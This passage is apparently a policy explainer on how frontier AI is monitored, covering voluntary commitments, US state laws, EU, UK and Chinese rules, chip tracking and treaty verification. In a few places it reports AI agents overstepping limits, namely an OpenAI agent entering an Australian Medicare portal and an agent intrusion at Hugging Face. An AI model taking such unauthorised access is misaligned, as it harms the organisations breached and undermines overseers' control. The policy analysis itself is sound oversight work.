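Wang and colleagues found that the White House had created no way to check compliance. They recommended precise commitments and public evidence of progress, such as a report from each company after six months. OpenAI (2025) published an account of its own safety work in February 2025, after the study's cut-off, but outsiders still have to decide whether to believe it. In 2024 Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that the company had not kept a pledge to devote 20 per cent of its computing power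 to safety. Altman reaffirmed the pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Outsiders would need OpenAI's computing records to check whether it had kept the pledge.

Companies can also change a promise openly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety plan it first published in 2023. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the payoff example, since a company loses more by pausing when a close rival keeps going. It also means the pledge could have failed when it mattered most, with several companies racing to build a dangerous system.

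A company may also delay telling the people affected by an incident. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company notified the Australian government only months later. By comparison, SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports, and the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours.

To judge a delay like this, an outsider needs to know both when the access happened and when the company discovered it. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would start only when a company had good reason to believe an incident had occurred, so a company with poor internal monitoring could report an intrusion months after it happened and still meet the deadline. A reporting requirement therefore works better when companies are also required to monitor for incidents.

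### Whether voluntary schemes lead to laws

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that these schemes let companies and evaluators work out methods that a law can later require. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The first seven signed in July 2023, and in October President Biden issued an order requiring reports on large training runs. The pledges did not prevent this binding requirement, although the order may have been planned anyway. The voluntary commitments remained after Trump revoked the order in 2025.

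Anthropic's record also shows that a company can support stricter rules after adopting voluntary ones, though Anthropic may have wanted such laws from the beginning. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, it welcomed companies' voluntary safety plans but argued that governments needed to enforce the plans' transparency. It later backed SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois. The Decoder reported that by June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was not enough and wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models.

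Critics argue that voluntary schemes delay laws by making them seem unnecessary. Trump called the Accord "self-policing", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets it as a move towards lighter regulation despite growing calls for binding rules. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops, but gave no date. OpenAI signed even though its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund a super PAC that opposes state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025).

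Those facts show a motive for delay more clearly than they show that the Accord caused any. The dispute over preemption was already holding up the FRONTIER Act before the companies signed the Accord. If the Accord kept anyone from introducing a bill, though, there would be little record of it. The evidence that voluntary practice helps later legislation is somewhat better, because SB 53 required safety plans that several companies already published. That suggests voluntary practice can influence what laws contain, but it doesn't show that the voluntary plans made a law more likely to pass.

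A forecaster can learn more from how the signatories respond to a specific bill. If they support a law that makes the Accord's outside audits compulsory, the Accord will have helped prepare for it. If they cite their audits as a reason to reject the law, that would be evidence that the Accord is delaying legislation.

### How to tell a working commitment from a nominal one

| What to check | Signs of a working commitment | Signs of a nominal commitment |
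|---|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators choose their questions and can speak privately with staff | The company chooses the models, records and staff |
| Publication | Evaluators publish without approval and can challenge redactions | The company can block findings or hide its redactions |
| Independence | Evaluators own no shares and can afford to lose the company's cooperation | The company chooses, pays and can replace its evaluator |
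| Cost of withdrawal | The company must give notice and reasons, or face a penalty | The company can leave at any time without explanation |

Access also has to last long enough to be useful. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

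METR's arrangement at Anthropic is strong on publication because METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. METR's independence is harder to judge. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and METR needs developers' cooperation to do this work.

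A consequence for withdrawing is the condition that voluntary schemes most often lack. The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment carried out with several developers, allowed any company to leave partway through for any reason. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but a bank can't remove its examiners.

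A company's promise is harder to abandon when it is made to someone with legal power. OpenAI made safety commitments to state attorneys general as part of its corporate restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these commitments cover the kinds of decisions that led to the Hugging Face incident, including how to test and supervise an unreleased model. If OpenAI broke them, the attorneys general could do more than an evaluator who can only publish a critical report.

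## How monitoring rules spread or stall across jurisdictions

In December 2025, less than three months after California enacted SB 53, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois followed in 2026 and added outside audits. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. Political scientists speak of policy diffusion when one government's choice makes another government more likely, or sometimes less likely, to make the same choice.

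### Four ways a policy spreads

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied how three kinds of antismoking rule spread among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of four mechanisms:

- **Learning.** Officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere, including how it went down politically, and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded.
- **Economic competition.** Officials ask whether a rule would drive business to neighbouring places that lack it.
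- **Imitation.** Officials copy a government they want to resemble, usually a larger one, without much thought about the results.
- **Coercion.** A more powerful government pushes others towards a policy or stops them from adopting it. Cities were at particular risk of this from their state governments.

Shipan and Volden found that imitation faded sooner than the other effects and that large cities were better at learning than small ones. They also note that the tobacco industry sought state laws that would preempt stricter local ones. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) explains that coercion between countries usually consists of threatened sanctions or promised aid.

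Shipan and Volden couldn't observe learning directly, so they measured the opportunity to learn, which grows as more cities in a state adopt a rule. That measure was reasonable for antismoking laws, which cities rarely repealed and which research had found effective. AI reporting laws have no such record. New York's governor signed RAISE on 19 December 2025, nearly two weeks before California's law took effect. The Illinois legislature passed its bill in May 2026, and California's first summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. Neither state could have known whether California's law made AI safer, but both could learn that a governor would sign such a law and that large developers would tolerate it.

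Competition between states should matter less for AI monitoring rules than it does for taxes or welfare. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that where a company is headquartered doesn't settle whether the law applies. A developer can't avoid the law by moving its office to Texas if it still has customers in New York.

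### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford described another way for rules to travel in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies may follow European Union rules worldwide even where no other government requires it, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Other governments may then pass similar laws, sometimes at the request of companies that already comply and want their competitors to do the same. That is the de jure effect. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect:

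1. The market is too large for companies to abandon.
2. The government has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. It prefers stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The rules follow the customer's location, so companies can't escape them by moving.
5. Companies can't easily, or cheaply, run one version of their business for that market and another for everyone else.

The EU meets the first condition, a large market, for most AI developers. It also meets the fourth, that companies can't avoid the rules by relocating, because its AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever the company is based. It is doubtful that monitoring meets the fifth, which Bradford calls non-divisibility and which requires that following different rules in different markets be impractical. A company can't easily train a separate model for each country, but it can send a report to one government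 and not to another.

### Telling copying from parallel invention

Two legislatures facing the same problem may write similar laws independently. Gilardi (2016) therefore distinguishes diffusion, a process, from convergence, which means only that policies have become more alike. Shared wording, shared sponsors or lobbyists, timing, and the reasons officials give can help show whether similar laws resulted from diffusion.

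Shared wording is stronger evidence of copying when it is unusual. Under the New York, Illinois and California laws, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage to property, a rule that three drafters working separately would be unlikely to think of. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is much weaker evidence, because European data-protection law already used that period for data breaches.

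Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clause about shares would appear in 60 per cent of copied bills and 3 per cent of independently written ones. If a bill was equally likely to be copied or independent, finding the clause raises the chance of copying from 50 to about 95 per cent. If the 72-hour deadline would appear in 60 per cent of copied bills and 30 per cent of independent ones, finding it instead raises the chance only to 67 per cent.

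### New York adopts much of California's text

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, so the first version was not a copy of that law. It became one largely through chapter amendments, a New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill and legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a mixture of the two texts. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the article that the signed bill created and replaces it with a new one.

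The amendments weakened the law in several ways:

- The original law prohibited developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new text only makes them assess and report on such risks.
- Maximum fines fell by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.
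- The original law also covered "distilled" models, smaller ones trained to mimic a larger model. The new definition leaves them out.
- The heaviest duties now depend on a developer's revenue, as in California, and no longer on how much it spends on computing power.

One change went the other way, with New York lowering its threshold for critical harm to match California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that the signed version set the threshold at 100 deaths, while California's was 50.

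New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, could veto the RAISE Act, and the technology industry was at least partly behind the changes to it. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after companies had lobbied against it. California's law gave her a text she could sign without being the first governor to do so, and it gave opponents of the stronger bill an alternative to offer. Supporters had given up audits and whistleblower protection before the legislature voted. Bores said that existing labour law covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

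New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which the largest developers pay for and which can write further rules. In November 2026 the office opened a portal where those developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state also has a new $55 million centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. The attorney general set up an enforcement unit on 17 November. The office, portal and enforcement unit are good signs that the law will operate, although nobody has yet filed an incident report under it.

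The amended law gives another reason to be careful about crediting California for the resemblance between the state laws. Its findings state that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, and that the law is needed because some developers provide too little information. Part of the resemblance therefore comes from a shared source, the companies' own policies.

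### Illinois adds outside audits

The evidence of copying is stronger in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced in February, proposed a public computing cloud called "ILCompute". California's SB 53 had called its own version "CalCompute". Another Illinois bill with the same title, SB 315, began in January 2025 with different text, which a Senate amendment replaced entirely before the Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

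The Daily Herald described Illinois's SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws, and quoted Governor JB Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the Senate vote was 52–5 and that the sponsors negotiated amendments with Anthropic and Senate Republicans. Anthropic supported the bill, as it had the California and New York laws.

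| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Heaviest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
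| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois took its definitions and whistleblower rules from California. Its fines, fees for large developers and ownership disclosure requirement match New York's. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires an audit. New York's RAISE, as Bores introduced it, and an intermediate version of California's SB 53 both included audits, but the sponsors gave them up.

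The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. Each year the developer hires an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor the material it needs, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. It may insist that the auditor reads this on site and takes no copies.
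3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any serious departures and assesses its internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to outside verification. The move is limited because the auditor checks only whether the developer has made the required disclosures and follows its own safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would also have verifiers decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The Illinois fine is also low enough that, if an audit cost $5 million, a developer would save money by skipping it and paying the fine, though it would be publicly breaking the law.

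A state that copies another state's law also copies its gaps. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not qualify, so it isn't clear that either law would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

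All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed these laws. A Republican state would be a better test of how far the model can spread, and Utah came closest. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then withdrew it in 2026. He plans to bring it back in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Because Fiefia withdrew the bill himself, there is no vote to show who opposed it.

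### Federal attempts to stop the states

While these laws spread, Republicans in Washington tried three times in 2025 to limit the states' power to regulate AI. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that summer's budget reconciliation bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate and so could pass without Democratic votes. But Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium on 1 July, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1.

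The moratorium failed on the Senate floor, opposed by states that wanted to keep their laws on matters such as child safety and deepfakes. The 99 to 1 vote to remove it makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because even Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted for removal once it had clearly failed. The idea soon returned, which would have surprised a forecaster who treated the vote as a measure of senators' views.

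*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were reviving preemption with new language. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill but left it out in December. This time the proposal was blocked in private negotiations over the bill's final text. Democrats could refuse it because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and several Republican governors also objected.

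President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules impliedly override some state AI laws. The center disputed that statement too.

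The order didn't stop the frontier laws. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after it, and Illinois acted the following year. Federal pressure may have had more effect in Colorado. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered uses such as hiring and lending, with a weaker law based on giving people notice. It did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the 2024 act when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits may only have hastened a change that was likely anyway.

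The industry wants preemption for much the same reason the tobacco companies did, which is that fighting state bills one at a time is expensive and uncertain. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In May 2026, for example, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The group also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

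Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law from the new Congress must get past a president who prefers light regulation. Democrats can refuse to preempt state laws unless the law also imposes strong federal duties. If neither side gives way, state laws stay in force, so deadlock favours the states that have already acted.

### The European Union

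The EU regulated frontier developers before any US state did. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, nearly left them to regulate themselves. In late 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed a voluntary code in place of binding duties on the most general models, partly to protect European start-ups. Because the member states could block the Act, the European Parliament had to compromise. The final Act kept binding duties but limited the heaviest ones to the most powerful models.

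Since August 2025 the EU has required every provider of a new general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, test their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

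A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter asks companies to send the Commission a report on each model and, in most cases, to have independent evaluators test it. It also gives deadlines for a first report on an incident:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
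- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing was voluntary, but the Act applies to companies that refuse, so Meta must still show the European Commission by other means that it complies.

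The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission doesn't have to announce each information request, the mildest of these powers, so a lack of public requests in the first months would be weak evidence that the rules aren't operating.

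Other parts of the Act have been delayed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the National Law Review reported as in force from 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay affects some monitoring, because those duties include incident reports. The stated reason was that technical standards weren't ready, but companies and several governments also worried about competing with the United States. This is diffusion through competition, since lighter rules abroad made it harder for the EU to keep its timetable. The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed, perhaps because they fall on a few large, mostly American companies, while the postponed duties affect thousands of European firms.

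### Why the United Kingdom tests models without a law

The UK has one of the strongest government testing teams in the world. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By the end of that year the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Developers share models with it voluntarily, and it has no power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

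The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It held more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, enough to pass a bill, so the rules depended on whether ministers chose to introduce one. Bills that ministers don't introduce have almost no chance of passing. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration and avoid putting off AI companies. The government was also courting American investment in data centres.

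Testing and legislation also differ in who pays. Taxpayers fund the institute, so developers, who get skilled testing for free, have little reason to object. A law would put costs on a few companies that can lobby against it. The institute's success may even have made a law look less urgent, because ministers already learn a good deal about new models. If developers stopped cooperating, ministers would lose that information and need the law they had postponed.

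### How China's filing rules arose

China has required companies to file information about their algorithms since 2022, longer than any of the governments above, but for a different purpose. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, wanted to know how recommendation systems might influence public opinion. Its rules gave services that could shape opinion or mobilise people ten working days from launch to file details with the agency. In 2023 it extended filing to generative AI offered to the public and added a security assessment.

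Guidance from 2024 sets out the tests officials wanted models to pass. A company must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering a list of risks, which begins with threats to the political system and also includes discrimination and commercial misconduct. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and the model must answer 90 per cent acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. By the end of March 2025, the agency had registered 346 generative AI services.

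China's filing rules are a form of monitoring, but they follow the government's interest in controlling information, and the 2023 rules exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A dangerous model used only inside a Chinese laboratory could therefore escape the filing rules. New York and Illinois, by contrast, ask the largest developers for regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

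China's proposal for a general AI law has also stalled. The State Council, the country's cabinet, put the law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Its control of that agenda lets it block the law. The delay most likely reflects an interest in economic growth, since officials want Chinese companies to catch up with American ones and can adjust narrow rules faster than a broad law. China's filing system seems to have developed independently of the Western laws rather than being an early source for them, since it shares no text or sponsors with them and the officials behind it gave different reasons.

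### Whether companies follow one set of rules worldwide

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) both describe the three American laws as a de facto national standard. In one sense they are, because any large developer with customers across the country must comply with all three. But the Brussels effect would predict that companies apply the rules even where no law requires them to, and this compliance doesn't show that they do.

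A company will follow the strictest rule everywhere if that costs less than keeping separate practices in different places. Which option costs less depends on the duty the rule imposes.

| Duty | Can a company confine it to one place? | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Partly; anyone can read it, but a company can write one for a single state | Readable worldwide, but its commitments may not apply everywhere |
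| Testing before release | Only by releasing different models or at different times | Wide, where the same model is on sale |
| Security for model weights | Hardly; the same weights serve many countries | Wide |
| Outside audit | Partly; the published summary is open to all, the full report is not | Mixed |
| Confidential incident report | Yes, at almost no cost | Only where a law requires it |

Companies' behaviour broadly fits this division. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework written for California's SB 53 alongside its general Responsible Scaling Policy, so a public document may still be written for one state's law. Companies also treat markets differently when a rule is costly. In 2024 Meta withheld some image-handling models from the EU because of EU regulations, so even models are partly divisible by market. ByteDance runs separate apps, Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere.

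OpenAI took several months to tell the Australian government that an agent had entered a Medicare portal, even though California's 15-day reporting deadline was already law. This is the clearest evidence against expecting companies to report incidents worldwide because one jurisdiction requires it. The evidence is imperfect, since the intrusion may not have met California's narrow definition of an incident. Even so, a government that wants to hear about incidents shouldn't count on another government's law.

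A short reporting deadline in one state may change how quickly companies write incident reports more easily than it changes who receives them. From January 2027, a developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours will have a finished report long before California's 15-day deadline. Sending it to California early would take almost no extra work, though California might then ask questions sooner. If companies wait until the fifteenth day, the two states will have different information until then, despite having nearly the same law.

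Governments can also pass reports to each other. New York's law lets its office share incident reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. A state with no reporting law could then learn of an incident without persuading its legislature to act, but it would depend on New York's willingness to share and on companies having reported the incident there.

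## Monitoring between rival states

The United States and China each have to worry that the other might use shared information to plan an attack, a risk New York doesn't face when it sends an incident report to another US state. They also have no authority above them to enforce an agreement. New York's attorney general can sue a developer that hides an incident, but a government whose rival hides a data centre can only protest, impose sanctions, leave the agreement or use force. Monitoring therefore requires a government's consent when it joins an agreement and again each time inspectors arrive.

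Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state that complies honestly and tracks down all its own chips must still convince its rivals that it has no large hidden stock.

### What an inspection proves and what it gives away

Inspectors who can see what every chip in a data centre is doing may also learn how a company trains its models, which military offices use the site and where an attacker could cut its power. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In symbols, let a_min be the least access that would convince a rival, and a_max the most access a state can give without endangering itself. Agreement is possible only if, for each state,

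a_min ≤ a_max

A better verification method reduces the access inspectors need, and rules that protect secrets during a visit increase the access the inspected state will allow. Distrust has the opposite effects, because suspicious governments want to see more and show less.

| Method | What it can prove | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists and is drawing power | Little that a rival can't already observe |
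| Sales and shipping records | Roughly how many chips a country should have | Suppliers, customers and total capacity |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Whether the declaration is accurate at those sites | Layout and security arrangements |
| Checking that chips are switched off | That nobody is using those chips | Little beyond the count |
| Full view of the work on each chip | Whether anyone is carrying out a prohibited training run | Training methods, customers and possibly military work |

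Switching the chips off provides strong evidence of compliance without revealing much, but the owner loses all use of them, so Barnett treats it as a last resort. States that want to keep running their existing AI systems have to let inspectors see more.

Exempting military sites from inspection can ruin a monitoring scheme, though it is tempting. If inspectors visit 20 of a country's 100 data centres at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of visiting the one that hosts a secret training run. But if ten of the 100 are exempt military sites, a government that wants to cheat will use one of those, and inspectors won't find the run even if they visit all the other 90. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power analysis and supply records could partly cover such sites without a full inspection.

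### China's objection to trackable chips

Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US limits on exports to China, and Washington had let sales resume only about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

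The regulator also referred to a call by US lawmakers for tracking on exported chips, which the Chip Security Act would have required. The proposal was already threatening a company's sales, although the bill had not yet moved in Congress.

Although the bill did not require a shutdown function, the Chinese concern is understandable. If chips in China responded to location requests from an American company, the US government might learn where China's computing power is located. Chinese officials could also suspect that the channel used for location requests could carry other commands.

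Some proposals would justify that suspicion. Barnett recommends that the next generation of chips work only with proof of their location, so that smugglers can't turn tracking off. This requirement comes very close to the remote shutdown that the regulator described. It would make the check better at catching smugglers, but it would also make the chips harder to sell in China and harder to build a treaty around. Letting Chinese engineers inspect the software might ease fears of a hidden shutdown command, but China would still have to reveal where its chips are.

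China may have had commercial motives too. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's more advanced H200 chips while China tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A warning about American backdoors helps Chinese chipmakers whether or not the backdoors exist. It is unclear from the summons alone how much China was motivated by fear of surveillance and how much by industrial policy.

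Either way, it gave chipmakers another argument against tracking. Besides saying that the technology was unproven, they could now say that a mandate would drive away foreign customers. The following month, Nvidia publicly warned against backdoors and kill switches. The argument about lost customers is weaker for the most advanced chips, because US law already keeps them out of China and Nvidia therefore loses no legal sales of them to Chinese distrust. It is stronger for chips that Nvidia may sell there, and for buyers in other countries who worry about American control and have another supplier.

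### What a treaty would ask of governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one of the most demanding proposals. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all cognitive tasks, likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with current methods. Their agreement would hold back its development until developers could do it safely, which might take decades. Governments would have to agree to several things:

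- They would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a hundredth of the training threshold in California's SB 53.
- They would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- They would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, at least until tamper-resistant monitoring on the chip was ready.
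- They would restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead an executive council and could each verify compliance independently, including through their intelligence agencies. They concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and could leak sensitive information, and that the political will needed for it is lacking.

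Different parts of the plan need different people's consent.

| Demand | Whose consent matters most | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres | The United States, China and other host states | A rival gets a list of targets |
| Admit inspectors | Host governments and the companies that own the sites | Visits expose commercial and military secrets |
| Register new chips | Governments whose firms make chips, memory and manufacturing equipment | Buyers may look for unregistered suppliers |
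| Find chips already sold | Every state with a large stock | Searches are intrusive, and smuggled chips have few records |
| Limit training | The United States and China first | Each fears that the other will cheat and pull ahead |

New chips are the easiest to track, because a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and a few suppliers provide the memory and the most advanced manufacturing machines. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could therefore contribute a great deal. Taiwan's role would be awkward, because its factories are central to any registry, but China doesn't recognise it as a state and would object to it signing an agreement as one.

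A registry would also need China's consent to cover chips that China makes itself. US export limits on chips give China more reason to build its own chip industry, while export limits on manufacturing equipment slow that industry's growth. Barnett favours keeping such equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification later.

An agreement could begin with a few states, but many would eventually have to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without wider enforcement might hold for a couple of years before someone else did. They expect the two powers to attract nearly all other states through security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. This judgement about the two countries' influence is untested. *Verification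 for International AI Governance*, also from 2025, found that states could verify some less ambitious agreements with existing hardware.

### Whether waiting makes agreement harder

Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Several of the reasons are technical, and they raise a_min, the access that rivals need for reassurance.

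Better algorithms are one example. Estimates that Barnett cites put the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold. If r is that factor, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 after

t = ln(100) / ln(r)

years, which is about 4.2 years if r is 3 and 1.1 years if r is 60. At that point, a developer could train the model without approval under the draft agreement's original thresholds. Governments could lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to look inside many more, smaller sites. The draft's limits on research are there partly to slow this process.

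A model is also much harder to control once it exists. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights may take up about a terabyte, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. An agreement made after a dangerous model exists would therefore have to cover how people use even small groups of chips.

The political reasons concern what governments would be willing to do. As businesses, armies and ordinary users come to depend on AI, stopping further development will cause more immediate disruption. AI companies will have more money and influence to oppose limits, and may use their own systems to persuade the public. If more countries became AI powers, or fewer were aligned with the United States or China, an agreement would have to include more countries. War between the United States and China would rule out an agreement for as long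 as it lasted.

Of these changes, Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and public dependence as hard to reverse, but considers company influence and states' refusal of inspections reversible. On this account, a government that rejects inspectors today may accept them later, though the inspections may provide less evidence by then.

The argument about dependence is plausible but not yet well supported. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI, and the anger over data centres in the 2026 midterms fits that possibility at least as well as it fits the dependence argument. People can use a product every day and still want the government to restrict its maker. The prediction is also hard to test, because the paper gives no date or measurable threshold at which restraint becomes impossible, on the grounds that nobody knows where that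 point lies. That uncertainty is also a reason to take cheap steps early. Barnett's recommended steps include tracking chips, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and exchanging the locations of major data centres with rivals.

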